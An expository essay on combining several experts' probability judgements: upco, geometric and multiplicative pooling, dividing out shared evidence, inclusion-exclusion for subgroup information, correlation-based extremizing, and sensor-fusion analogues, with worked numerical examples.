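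One way to avoid the problem is to ask people how much their evidence changed their odds, instead of what probability they ended up with. *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, recommends this. In its example, Jane and James both think there is a 20% chance that a coin is unfair, in which case it lands heads 75% of the time. Each then flips it five times. Jane gets five heads and now gives a 65% chance that the coin is unfair, while James gets four and gives 39%. The average is 52% and upco gives 55%, but all ten flips together support 83%. If Jane instead reports a likelihood ratio of 7.6 and James one of 2.5, anyone can multiply these by their own starting odds and get the right answer. A listener can do this without knowing Jane's and James's starting odds, but must know that they saw different flips.

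### Experts with different baselines

People can read the same background information differently and start from different priors. Dietrich's general formula divides each person's opinion by that person's own prior, and then multiplies the results by a prior p for the group:

p(A) × [P₁(A)/p₁(A)] × … × [Pₙ(A)/pₙ(A)]

Someone still has to choose p. Dietrich considers using an even prior or appointing a person to choose one, but finds both options somewhat arbitrary and undemocratic. The remaining option is to pool the individual priors. This is easier than the original pooling problem because everyone's prior rests on the same information, so nobody needs extra weight for being better informed, and if all the priors agree, the group has no reason to depart from them.

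Suppose one expert moved from 20% to 50% and another moved from 50% to 80%. Each found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, so together their evidence multiplies the odds by 16. Starting from the first expert's prior gives 80%, and starting from the second's gives 94%. Dietrich recommends starting from the geometric pool of the two priors, which is 33% here and gives a final answer of 89%. In log odds, this method averages the experts' priors and adds the sum of their updates. A linear pool of the priors would have given 90%, so the choice of pool makes little difference here.

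The main reason to choose the geometric pool is that it ends the conflict between the two tests of updating. Geometric pooling handled only public evidence correctly, and upco handled only private evidence correctly. In the earlier example, the geologists put the probability of groundwater at 10% and 50%, and the survey multiplies the odds by 9. Before anyone reads the survey, their geometric pool is 25%.

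- If both geologists read the survey, it becomes part of their common information. Their baselines rise to 50% and 90% along with their opinions, and the pool is 75%.
- If only the first geologist reads it, the baselines stay at 10% and 50%. The pool of the baselines is still 25%, and one movement by a factor of 9 takes it to 75%.
- If the group pools first and reads the survey afterwards, 25% also becomes 75%.

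Dietrich proves that a formula of this type passes both tests exactly when the rule for pooling the priors is externally Bayesian. Geometric pooling and upco can't pass both tests alone because they use only current opinions, which don't show whether evidence was public or private.

Dietrich also suggests a shortcut for groups with a lot of evidence, which is to leave out p and just multiply everyone's ratios of new to old opinion, on the grounds that strong combined evidence will outweigh any reasonable prior. This is risky for rare events. If two experts each moved from 1% to 10%, the shortcut gives 99% instead of 55%.

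### Evidence that everyone has seen

So far, the experts have shared only their background. Suppose they have also all read the same report. Easwaran and colleagues note that upco then counts the report "n-tuply", once for each of the n peers. If five people have read a report with a likelihood ratio of 3, upco multiplies the odds by 243.

Dividing out the original baseline doesn't correct for shared evidence. Two experts might both start at 10% and read the same report, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. Each also makes a separate private finding with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each expert's odds are then 1/9 × 3 × 2 = 2/3, so both say 40%. Dividing out the baseline leaves each expert with a likelihood ratio of 6, and combining these gives odds of 1/9 × 6 × 6 = 4, or 80%, because the report is counted twice. The correct odds on all the evidence are 1/9 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 4/3, or 57%.

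| Method | Odds | Probability | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upco | 4/9 | 31% | Counts the baseline and the report twice |
| Divide by the baseline odds | 4 | 80% | Counts the report twice |
| Geometric pooling | 2/3 | 40% | Gives each private finding half its weight |
| Divide by the odds on everything both have seen | 4/3 | 57% | Nothing |

Upco counts both the favourable report and the low baseline twice, and its answer is too low because the baseline has the larger effect. With ten such experts, all still saying 40%, the right answer would rise to 99.7% while upco's would fall to 1.7%.

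The method in the last row uses the earlier formula with a different prior. The starting point of 10% is out of date once both experts have read the report. Their shared prior is now 25%, the probability they would assign after reading only the report. Each expert's odds are 2/3, so their product is 4/9, and dividing by the prior odds of 1/3 gives 4/3. Dietrich's "prior" always means an opinion based on everything the whole group knows, however recently they learned it.

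To use this method, the two experts must agree on what they would have thought if they had read only the report. Dietrich points out that they can discuss this openly, since both have read it. They may still find it hard to set aside what they learned privately.

Geometric pooling's error is more predictable here. With equal weights, each piece of evidence counts in proportion to the share of experts who have it, so none counts more than once. Averaging log odds is therefore a cautious choice when nobody knows how much the experts' evidence overlaps, although private evidence counts for less as the group grows. Arithmetic averages have a similar weakness. According to *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, any weighted average of forecasts must trade off underweighting private information against overweighting shared information.

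Engineers face the same problem when several sensors track one object, such as an aircraft. Each sensor produces a probability distribution for the object's position, partly from data the other sensors also use. *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* (2024) explains that multiplying two such distributions counts the common information twice and makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Dividing the product once by the distribution based on the common information gives the exact Bayesian answer. Errors can build up if the sensors keep exchanging estimates without this correction. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) describes how estimates across the whole network eventually become confident and wrong, which engineers call "rumor propagation" or "data incest". The exact methods avoid this by recording where every piece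 of information came from. Where that isn't possible, engineers commonly average the distributions instead. *Bayesian data fusion with shared priors* (2022) lists the arithmetic and geometric averages as the two popular ways to avoid counting data several times.

### Evidence that only some have seen

With two people, every piece of evidence is either private or common to both. With three or more, there can also be subgroup information, which is known to more than one person but not to everyone. Dietrich describes three jurors who have all read the charge. Juror 1 also heard the first witness and noticed that the defendant was nervous. Juror 2 heard the second witness and noticed the defendant smiling. Juror 3 heard both witnesses and had a private chat with the defendant.

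Dietrich assumes that the separate pieces of evidence are independent given each outcome, and proves that the jurors' total evidence is then independent if and only if there is no subgroup information. When there is some, the people who share it have positively correlated evidence under at least one outcome.

Jurors 1 and 3 both heard the first witness, so their evidence is not independent even if we assume the defendant is guilty. Given guilt, let w be the probability of the first witness's testimony, a the probability of the nervousness, and c the probability of what came up in the private chat. If we ignore the second witness for simplicity, juror 1's evidence has probability a × w and juror 3's has probability c × w. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be a × c × w². But the witness testifies only once, so the true probability is a × c × w, which is larger whenever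 w is less than 1.

Suppose the charge alone makes every juror 20% confident of guilt, which is odds of 1/4. The likelihood ratios of the other evidence are 4 for the first witness, 6 for the second, 1.5 for the nervousness, 2 for the smiles and 1/2 for the chat.

| | Evidence besides the charge | Odds of guilt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | First witness, nervousness | 1.5 | 60% |
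| Juror 2 | Second witness, smiles | 3 | 75% |
| Juror 3 | Both witnesses, chat | 3 | 75% |
| Someone with everything | All five | 9 | 90% |

If the jury multiplies the three odds and divides twice by the odds on the charge, it gets 99.5%, because this counts each witness twice. Geometric pooling gives 70%. Upco gives 93%, which is close to the right answer only because two errors happen to offset each other. Counting both witnesses twice makes the odds 24 times too high, and counting the charge three times makes them 16 times too low.

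Dietrich first suggests removing subgroup information by sharing it with everyone. If juror 3 and the others report exactly what both witnesses said, the witnesses become part of the common information. The jurors' common opinion rises to 86%, and their own opinions become 90%, 92% and 75%. Multiplying the odds for their own opinions and dividing twice by the common odds of 6 gives the correct odds of 9. The jurors still don't have to describe the smile, the nervousness or the chat.

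### Counting every piece once

The testimony might be too long or technical to pass on. For such cases, Dietrich extends the formula to any pattern of overlap. Besides the individual opinions, the group needs an opinion from each set of people who share information, based only on the information they all have. In the jury, jurors 1 and 3 share the charge and the first witness, which support odds of 1, or 50%. Jurors 2 and 3 share the charge and the second witness, which support odds of 1.5, or 60%. Jurors 1 and 2 share only the charge, which supports odds of 1/4.

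The calculation then applies the two-person formula three times.

1. Combine what jurors 1 and 3 share with what jurors 2 and 3 share. Both include the charge, so the odds are 1 × 1.5 ÷ 1/4 = 6. This is the opinion of an imaginary person who has read the charge and heard both witnesses.
2. Combine juror 1 with juror 2. They too have only the charge in common, so the odds are 1.5 × 3 ÷ 1/4 = 18.
3. Combine this result with juror 3. Jurors 1 and 2 together have heard both witnesses, and so has juror 3, so the common part is the opinion from step 1. The odds are 18 × 3 ÷ 6 = 9.

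We can check the method against the principle of inclusion and exclusion, which mathematicians use to count things that belong to overlapping groups. For three people, it gives

(P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₁₂₃) / (P₁₂ × P₁₃ × P₂₃)

where P₁₂ is the opinion based on what persons 1 and 2 both know, and P₁₂₃ is the opinion based on what all three know. Putting the three steps together produces this same expression. In the jury, it gives (1.5 × 3 × 3 × 1/4) / (1/4 × 1 × 1.5) = 9.

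The formula works because each piece of evidence ends up with a total count of one.

| Evidence known to | Single opinions | Opinions of pairs | Opinion of all three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two people | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | −3 | +1 | 1 |

For larger groups, one multiplies the single opinions, divides by those of pairs, multiplies by those of threes, and so on. *Event-Triggered Distributed Target Tracking via PRIMEX* (2026) gives such an alternating formula for sensor networks, but calls it impractical where bandwidth is limited, because every sensor would have to recognise which incoming data it had already used. Forecasts of quantities follow the same pattern, with addition and subtraction in place of multiplication and division. In *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025), every possible subset of the experts has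 one independent signal, and each expert's forecast is the sum of the signals that the expert sees. The ideal combined forecast is the sum of all the signals, each counted once.

The difficulty is getting the inputs. A group of n people has 2ⁿ − 1 possible subgroups, which is 31 for five people and more than a million for twenty. Each subgroup with shared evidence would have to meet, identify that evidence, and agree on what it alone would support. Dietrich's step-by-step method may also need an opinion for every imaginary person whose knowledge can be built from the subgroups. There are 127 of these imaginary people for a group of three and over two billion for a group of five. The inclusion and exclusion formula needs at most one opinion per subgroup.

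Real groups may have a simpler structure. Dietrich imagines a climate panel in which the physicists share some information among themselves, as do the biologists and the meteorologists, and everything else is either private or known to all. The panel then needs only n + 4 opinions. If every expert belongs to exactly one field, the panel can first pool the opinions within each field and divide out what that field has in common, then pool the results across fields and divide out what everyone has in common.

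Suppose two fields have two experts each, and all four experts say 50%. The information all four share supports 20%, and each field's own literature raises that to 33%. Pooling within a field gives odds of 1 × 1 ÷ 1/2 = 2, and pooling the two fields gives 2 × 2 ÷ 1/4 = 16, or 94%. Upco would give 50%, and dividing out only the 20% would give 98%.

Even with a complete list of who knows what, the formula works only if everyone in a subgroup agrees on what their shared evidence means and different pieces of evidence are independent. If the two witnesses had talked to each other before the trial, their testimony would overlap, and a list of who heard which witness would not show it.

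Asking experts for their reasons can help to find the overlap. *Tell Me Why* (2025) studies experts who report one after another and may explain their forecasts. If their signals have correlation ρ, the explanations add value when ρ is strictly between 0 and 1, because they help later experts separate overlapping information. They add no value when the signals have nothing in common, since there is nothing to separate, or when the signals are identical, since the later reports contain nothing new.

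Another approach is to merge duplicate evidence before combining anything. *LEAP* (2026), a method for forecasting with large language models, starts from a base rate and multiplies it by a likelihood for each piece of evidence. Since two news articles may be copies of each other or have the same source, the method first groups dependent pieces into clusters. This is easier with documents than with experts, who have already combined the evidence into their probabilities.

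### People who have already talked

Conversation also creates overlap, even when nobody mentions any evidence. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of three peers with independent evidence, one at 80% and two at 60%. If the first peer hears the other two opinions and applies upco, their odds become 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9, or a probability of 90%.

Now suppose the two peers at 60% first update on each other with upco, and both move to 69%. If the first peer, whose odds are 4, then multiplies by both of their new odds, the result is 4 × 2.25 × 2.25 = 20.25, or 95%. This is what the first peer would get from four independent people at 60%. Each of the two updated probabilities reflects both people's evidence, so the first peer has counted that evidence twice.

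The error grows if people keep pooling their probabilities. Two people who start at 60% and apply upco every time they meet will go to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, although neither learns anything new after the first conversation.

Easwaran and colleagues repair the example by giving each of the two peers a weight of one half, because together they now count as one independent person. The first peer's odds become 4 × √2.25 × √2.25 = 9, which is again a probability of 90%. For a larger group that has fully merged its opinions, each person's weight would be one divided by the size of the group.

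The half weights are a special case of dividing out what people share. After their conversation, the two peers have the same evidence and the same opinion, 69%, or odds of 2.25. Multiplying their odds and dividing by the shared odds gives 2.25 × 2.25 ÷ 2.25 = 2.25, the same as with half weights.

The two methods give different answers if either peer learns anything new. Suppose one of them later makes an independent finding with a likelihood ratio of 2, which takes that peer's odds from 2.25 to 4.5. The correct answer for the first peer is then 4 × 4.5 = 18, or 95%. Dividing out the common opinion still gives 95%. Half weights give 93% because they also halve the weight of the new finding, so they are exact only when the overlap is total.

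### Same evidence or separate evidence

Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when everyone has the same information. When each person has separate private information, they recommend multiplicative pooling, with the common background divided out. Neyman makes nearly the same distinction, but thinks either kind of average is sensible when the evidence is identical or heavily overlapping.

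The rule for separate information follows from Bayes' rule, given the independence assumptions. The rule for identical information, geometric pooling, is less well justified. It compromises between different interpretations, which is reasonable if they reflect lasting differences in judgment. But people who look at the same facts can also make independent mistakes, as the two doctors might have done. In that case their agreement supports extra confidence, which geometric pooling leaves out.

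One group can also need both rules. The two peers who have already talked have the same evidence, so geometric pooling is right for them and gives 69%. The first peer's evidence is separate from theirs, so multiplying is right for the next step and gives 90%. Dietrich's formula for different baselines combines the two rules similarly, by averaging opinions about the common background and multiplying in the private evidence.

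All of these calculations require knowing which evidence each person has seen. When nobody knows this, the overlap has to be estimated. For example, *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes asking people to predict the average of everyone else's answers.

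## Estimating the overlap when it cannot be listed

When nobody can list the evidence that the experts share, somebody has to estimate how much there is. Neyman gives a medical example. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a positive test is ten times as likely for those who have it, so a positive result raises the probability to about 1%. Suppose a second test of the same strength also comes back positive. The probability rises to 9% if the two tests err independently, but stays at about 1% if the second test always agrees with the first. A patient who doesn't know how the tests' errors are related can't choose between these figures.

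### Treating the reports as data

Proponents of the supra-Bayesian approach think that whoever wants the combined probability should treat the experts' reports as data, like readings from an instrument, and apply Bayes' rule to them. They hold that no fixed pooling rule is right. Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, described a decision maker who knows little about a question and has to combine several experts' distributions. Morris developed the idea of reports as data into a general theory in 1974, and Lindley extended it in the 1980s.

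Suppose two weather forecasters have both said 70% on 200 past days, and it rained on 170 of them. The next time both say 70%, the chance of rain is about 85%. We don't need to know whether they use the same radar or what probability each started from, because the record already reflects both.

Dietrich objects that the likelihoods are rarely available, the problem that led Easwaran and colleagues to look for a shortcut. Five experts who round to the nearest tenth can produce 161,051 different sets of reports, and no panel has a record long enough to show how probable each one is. A pooling rule needs only the reports. To use likelihoods in the most common version of the problem, according to Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, the decision maker must know the prior, how each expert's observations depend on the truth, and how different experts'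 observations depend on each other.

The usual approach is to assume a form for the joint distribution that a few numbers can fully describe. According to Koliander and colleagues, most early work assumed that the experts' errors follow a joint normal distribution. Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) developed a model of this kind and found that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the dependence between the experts.

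### One number for the overlap

For a yes-or-no question, a model based on the normal distribution gives a formula with a single unknown. All n experts start from the same baseline, and expert i's evidence moves that expert's log odds by xᵢ. The model makes three assumptions.

- If the event is going to happen, each expert's movement has a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². If it isn't, the mean is −m and the variance is the same. The experts are therefore equally informative.
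- Once we know the truth, the movements are jointly normal and any two of them have correlation r.
- Each expert judges the strength of their own evidence correctly, so xᵢ is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio.

The pooled probability then follows in three steps.

1. Only the average movement matters. The differences between experts have the same distribution whether or not the event happens, and they are independent of the average, so they are not evidence either way.
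2. If a normal observation x has mean m or −m and variance v, its log likelihood ratio is 2mx/v. For one expert v is s², and the result must equal x itself, so 2m = s².
3. The average of n movements has the same two means, but its variance is s² × (1 + (n−1)r)/n. Its log likelihood ratio is therefore the average movement multiplied by n/(1 + (n−1)r).

This gives

pooled log odds = baseline log odds + d × average movement

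d = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

If r is 1, then d is 1 and the pooled log odds are the average of the experts' log odds, which is geometric pooling. If r is 0, then d is n and the pool adds all the movements, which is multiplicative pooling with the baseline divided out. This is the same as upco when the baseline is 50%.

We can also write the pooled log odds as d times the experts' average log odds plus (1−d) times the baseline log odds. The baseline cancels only when d is 1, so anyone who uses another value has to state a baseline.

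The table shows the effect of the correlation on ten experts who all started at 5% and now say 10%.

| Correlation r | d | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 17% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

A correlation of only 0.1 lowers the answer from 99% to 73%. Few people could tell from reading ten experts' reports whether the correlation was 0 or 0.1, so adding up all the movements of a large panel is rarely safe.

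A smaller d also makes the pooled probability less sensitive to the baseline. When ten experts all say 10% and have independent evidence, raising the baseline from 9% to 11% lowers the pooled probability from 24% to 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, the same change lowers it only from 11% to 9%.

If each expert's evidence consists of a part everyone has and an independent private part, r is the common part's share of the expected weight of evidence. Knowing this share is much less useful than knowing what the common part supports. In the earlier example, ten experts each went from 10% to 40% after reading the same report and making a private finding, and dividing out the report gave 99.7%. Someone who knew only that about half of each expert's evidence was common would use a d of 1.8 and get 74%. This answer is lower because the same ten figures could also come from a strong report and weak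 private findings.

Bordley's 1982 formula allows for differences between experts. It multiplies the baseline odds by each expert's likelihood ratio, raised to that expert's own exponent. If the exponents are equal, d is their sum. Easwaran and colleagues suggest an exponent of 3/5 for each of five peers who count as three, so d is 3, which corresponds to a correlation of 1/6. With unequal experts, the normal model gives unequal exponents. If one expert knows everything another knows and more, the better informed expert gets an exponent of 1 and the other gets 0. An exponent can be negative when a poorly informed expert's report is mainly useful for detecting an error that a better informed expert has also made.

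A panel with a track record can estimate r from questions that have already resolved. The calculation has to treat questions that resolved "yes" separately from those that resolved "no", because good forecasters tend to move toward the right answer, and so in the same direction, even when their evidence is independent. Suppose ten experts have independent evidence, start at 50%, and typically end up around 73% when the answer is yes and 27% when it is no. Over questions split evenly between yes and no, their movements have a correlation of 1/3. Putting that figure into the formula gives a d of 2.5, but the right value is 10.

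### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n gives

d = 1 / (r + (1−r)/n)

If r is above 0, d approaches but never exceeds 1/r as the panel grows, because the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero. With a correlation of 0.5, d is 1.33 for two experts, 1.82 for ten and 1.98 for a hundred, and it stays below 2 however many experts are added.

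Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for estimates of a quantity, such as the height of a mountain. They showed that dependent sources provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper limits "remarkably low". If all the estimates are equally accurate and equally correlated, the smaller number is d. For example, a hundred surveyors whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide slightly less information than two with independent errors. They also found that the value of each further source can fall very quickly, and that even an unlimited number of sources can be much less valuable than perfect information.

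*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) gives a geometrical intuition for this result using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart two points are relative to the spread of the data in that direction. For the expert panel, we can plot each set of movements as a point with one coordinate per expert. True hypotheses form one cloud of points and false hypotheses form another. Each extra expert moves the centres of the clouds further apart. But correlated experts tend to be too high or too low together, so the clouds also stretch along the line joining their centres and overlap almost as much as before.

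The result implies that adding one independent expert can improve a panel more than adding many similar ones. A panel of ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to 1.82 independent experts. Adding ten more people of the same kind raises this to 1.90, while adding one equally well-informed person whose report is independent of the others, given the truth, raises it to 2.82.

### When successes are better known than failures

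So far, r has applied equally to favourable and unfavourable evidence. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when the two are treated differently. It builds on Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987), which analysed experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information.

In one of their examples, Ahmed and Beatrice are deciding whether to hire a television developer. Both start by treating every success rate as equally probable. Ahmed knows eight of the developer's shows, six of which succeeded, and gives the next one a 70% chance of success. Beatrice also knows eight, but only two succeeded, so she says 30%. When they compare lists, they find two shows in common, both failures. Together they know 14 shows, eight of which succeeded, which supports a probability of 56%. Averaging their probabilities, averaging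 their log odds and multiplying their odds would all give 50%, because each method counts the two shared failures twice.

Babic and colleagues also ask what the group could reasonably believe if nobody can compare lists. Suppose two people each know ten cases, seven of them successes, and both put the chance of success at 70%. (Their prior opinions were weak enough to ignore.)

| Cases that both people know | Combined record | Chance of success |
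|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| All ten | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| The seven successes only | 7 of 13 | 54% |
| The three failures only | 14 of 17 | 82% |

The third row could describe a drug whose favourable trials are published while unfavourable ones stay in the files of whoever ran them. The doctors have all read about the same successes, but each knows of different failures. The right combined forecast is then lower than any doctor's own forecast. If the baseline is 50%, no d of 1 or more can produce it.

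For two people with equal amounts of evidence, Babic and colleagues prove that the pooled probability must lie between

p₂/(2 − p₁) and (p₁ + p₂)/(1 + p₂)

where p₁ is the lower of the two forecasts. They point out that the range is narrow when both forecasts are close to 0 or 1. That is true of the probabilities, but not of the odds. If the two people agree, the lower bound is always half their odds and the upper bound is always twice their odds. Two forecasts of 1% could support anything from 0.5% to 2%, and for a rare disaster a factor of four may decide whether a precaution is worth its cost.

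The same model shows that separate evidence doesn't always justify a large d. Suppose two people start with a uniform prior, see six successes in eight cases each, and have no cases in common. Each says 70%, and their combined evidence supports 72%, which corresponds to a d of only 1.13. As with the earlier coin flips, the two samples remain closely correlated when we know only whether the next case succeeds. Experts who estimate how often something happens should therefore move each other's estimates much less than experts who have found separate clues about a single event.

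### Extremizing as an estimate of d

Forecasters often average several probabilities and then push the result towards 0 or 1, which they call extremizing. In the formula, this means choosing a d above 1 with a baseline of 50%.

In 2014, Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for making averaged forecasts more extreme. First, probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. If the right forecast is 95%, an expert can be 50 points too low but at most 5 points too high, so random errors pull the average towards the middle. Second, a sensible forecaster who knows that they have seen only part of the evidence stays closer to the baseline than someone with all of it would. When many such forecasters lean the same way for different reasons, their average is about as close to the baseline as a typical individual forecast, although the group has more evidence than any one member. This second reason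 also applies to averages of log odds.

Satopää and Ungar made the second argument precise by treating each forecaster as someone who sees part of the available information. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) explain in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* that the variance of an average forecast is provably too low. A well-calibrated forecast varies more from question to question when it uses more information, since someone with no information would give the baseline every time. Averaging instead cancels some of the variation in the individual forecasts, so the average can be underconfident even if every forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

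This reasoning supports moving away from the baseline, which need not be 50%. For the ten experts who went from 5% to 10%, a d of 1.8 gives 17%. Extremizing away from 50% with the same factor gives 2%, which is below the 5% baseline even though all ten experts raised their estimates.

### A factor for the worst case

Neyman and Roughgarden ask how much to extremize when one knows the baseline and nothing about the overlap. They imagine an opponent who sees the chosen rule and then arranges the experts' evidence so that the rule does as badly as possible. The rule is

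pooled forecast = baseline + d × (average forecast − baseline)

In their example, three models forecast economic growth of 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, and the historical average is 3%. The mean forecast is 1.3%. For three experts they recommend a d of 1.41, which lowers the forecast to 0.6%.

They score a rule by how much it reduces squared error compared with always reporting the baseline, as a share of the reduction possible with all the experts' evidence. The table gives the share each method can guarantee.

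| Number of experts | Recommended d | Trust one at random | Average | Average and extremize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 5 | 1.53 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 1.58 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

As the number of experts grows, the recommended d approaches √3 (about 1.73). Knowing the baseline is valuable in itself, because no rule that ignores it can guarantee more than 36% with five experts.

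Neyman and Roughgarden use two extreme cases to show how much any fixed d can achieve, and these cases also show why the factor stays so low. Each of k experts receives a number, and the quantity to forecast is the sum of all k numbers. If the numbers are independent and average zero, each expert forecasts only their own number, and the right d is k. If all the experts receive the same number, each forecasts the whole sum correctly, and the right d is 1. With identical evidence, a d of 2 overshoots the truth by as much as the baseline falls short of it, so a larger d is worse than ignoring the experts. With independent evidence, a d that is too small only leaves some of the evidence unused. The best compromise between the two cases is 2k/(k+1), which is what the correlation formula gives for an r of 0.5. The factor of 1.73 for a large panel corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58.

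The guarantee depends on an assumption that Neyman and Roughgarden call projective substitutes. Roughly, the assumption is that evidence has diminishing returns, so that learning one expert's evidence makes it easier to predict what another group of experts believes. In their example of a failure, two experts each see a random digit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the digits differ. Each expert says 50% whatever they see, although together they know the answer. No pooling rule can recover the answer from two reports of 50%. Neyman notes that medical tests can also complement each other in this way if they detect different subtypes of a disease.

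The theorem also concerns squared error and averages of the forecasts themselves. Applied directly to probabilities, the rule can give impossible results. If five experts average 90% and the baseline is 50%, it gives a forecast of 111%. People who use 1.73 for probabilities usually multiply the change in log odds instead, which avoids this problem, but the proof doesn't cover that version.

Even where the proof applies, 1.73 is the best protection against an opponent and may not suit an ordinary panel. Its guarantee for large panels is weak, at about 2.6/k, or less than 3% for a hundred experts. A reasonable estimate of the correlation, or a value of d fitted to past forecasts, is preferable when available.

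### Why engineers settle for d = 1

Engineers who combine estimates from sensors with unknown overlap usually don't extremize. Their standard method is covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997. Koliander and colleagues point out that, for normal distributions, it is a form of geometric pooling.

Suppose two sensors measure an aircraft's position along a line, with error variances v₁ and v₂. If the errors were independent, the combined precision would be the sum 1/v₁ + 1/v₂. Covariance intersection uses a weighted average instead, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

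1/v = w/v₁ + (1−w)/v₂

combined position = v × [w × position₁/v₁ + (1−w) × position₂/v₂]

With this method, v is at least as large as the true variance of the combined estimate's error, however the two sensors' errors are correlated. This is because the variance of a weighted average of two random quantities is at most the weighted average of their variances, whatever their correlation. Dividing each sensor's error by its variance gives quantities with variances 1/v₁ and 1/v₂, so the error in the square brackets has a variance of at most w/v₁ + (1−w)/v₂, which is 1/v. Multiplying that error by v multiplies its variance by v², so the combined estimate's error has a variance of at most v² × 1/v = v.

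This guarantee prevents the reported variance from understating the error, but it does not limit the size of the error. Suppose one radar has a variance of 1 square metre from east to west and 9 from north to south, while another has the reverse. With equal weights, covariance intersection reports a variance of 1.8 in both directions. If the errors were independent, adding the precisions would have given 0.9. The guarantee holds only if neither radar's stated variance is too small.

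Engineers accept the loss because sensors that repeatedly exchange estimates are prone to the "rumor propagation" described earlier. A panel that reports once has no such loop, so losing private evidence matters more and a d somewhat above 1 is easier to defend. The engineers' caution suits experts who read each other's forecasts every month and revise their own better than it suits such a panel.

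### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

Experts can also be correlated because they reason badly in the same way. Suppose ten engineers all start with a 5% chance that a dam will overflow, and all end at 20%. If they studied the same rainfall records and read them correctly, d is 1 and the answer is 20%. But if they all used a spreadsheet with the same error, the right answer could be 2% or 60%, and we can't tell which from the ten reports.

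The formula for d doesn't account for this doubt. When r is between 0 and 1, d is never below 1, because the formula assumes that each expert judges the strength of their own evidence correctly. Suppose instead that all the engineers have the same evidence, but half of the variance in their movements, given the truth, comes from mistakes they haven't allowed for. For a single engineer, the best estimate multiplies the movement by 1/2. If ten engineers make independent mistakes, these mostly cancel, and the factor rises to 0.91. If they all make the same mistake, the factor stays at 1/2 however many engineers we ask, and an estimate of 20% becomes 10%.

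The result is different if the experts have already allowed for their own possible mistakes, in which case each of the ten engineers would have halved their movement before reporting it. If their mistakes are independent, the reports have a correlation of 0.5 and d is 1.82, even though all ten have read the same records. This is why two doctors who work from one chart can make each other more confident. If they all make the same mistake, d is 1.

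Reducing the movement towards the baseline helps only if the baseline is sound. If the faulty spreadsheet also produced the engineers' 5%, every value of d leaves the mistake in place. If a panel of this type has usually overestimated such risks, the average needs to be corrected downwards, separately from the choice of d.

Another way to allow for a shared mistake is to treat "the method is sound" and "the method is worthless" as rival models and take a weighted average of their probabilities. If there is a 20% chance that the spreadsheet is worthless, in which case the baseline of 5% applies, the probability of an overflow is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. The adjustment is small here, but it can be proportionally much larger for very low probabilities. Suppose every engineer puts the chance of a collapse at one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that their common method is worthless and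 the true figure is one in a hundred. The overall probability is then about one in 10,000, roughly 100 times the engineers' estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that their method is worthless.

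## How the rules have done on simulated groups and real forecasts

Researchers have compared pooling rules on simulated groups, where they know exactly what evidence each member saw, and on real questions, where they know only the outcome.

### Fifty people and a coin

Geometric pooling did well in computer simulations run by the philosopher Igor Douven, and Pettigrew and Weisberg repeated some of them to find out why. In their version, 50 people try to learn a coin's chance of landing heads, which is one of 11 values from 0 to 1. Everyone starts with equal credence in each value. In every round, each person flips the coin once in private, updates, and then pools geometrically with everyone whose opinions are close enough to their own. After each round, Pettigrew and Weisberg measured the squared distance between each person's credences and the truth, and averaged it across the group. They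 then added up these averages over 500 rounds.

The simulated people didn't always follow Bayes' rule. Douven's alternative gives a bonus to whichever hypothesis best fits the new flip, and a bonus of zero is ordinary Bayesian updating. In the most accurate groups, people used a large bonus and were willing to pool with almost anyone. This looks like evidence for geometric pooling and against Bayes' rule.

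Pettigrew and Weisberg's simpler explanation is that the bonus makes everyone overreact to their own flip, which partly makes up for geometric pooling's underweighting of evidence. In a group of 50, pooling gives each person's evidence a fiftieth of its proper weight. If 30 of the first 50 flips land heads, the flips together should multiply the odds of a 60% coin against an even coin by 2.7, but pooling 50 Bayesian opinions multiplies those odds by only 1.02.

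Their amendment has each person treat one head as 50 heads, update by Bayes' rule, and then pool with the whole group. Averaging the 50 opinions divides that evidence by 50, so everyone ends up with the opinion that all 50 flips support. The next round doesn't count those flips twice, because everyone then holds the same opinion and averaging leaves it unchanged. A theorem by Greaves and Wallace implies that no other method has a better expected score in this setting. In a group of five, where less evidence is lost, the best bonus was zero.

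The simulations therefore give little support to geometric pooling on its own. The amended method does the same calculation as multiplicative pooling with the common prior divided out, but in a different order. It works because all the flips are separate and everyone knows the size of the group. The scores also don't measure what people believe between flipping and pooling, when someone who has seen one head is as confident as if they had seen 50.

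Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulated a different situation for each of several rules and confirmed that each rule recovers the correct probability when its assumptions hold. Their work also shows why the choice of score matters. If two sources say 30% and 80%, the arithmetic mean is 55%, the geometric pool is 57% and upco gives 63%. All three are above 50%, so only counting how often forecasts fall on the right side of 50% doesn't distinguish them.

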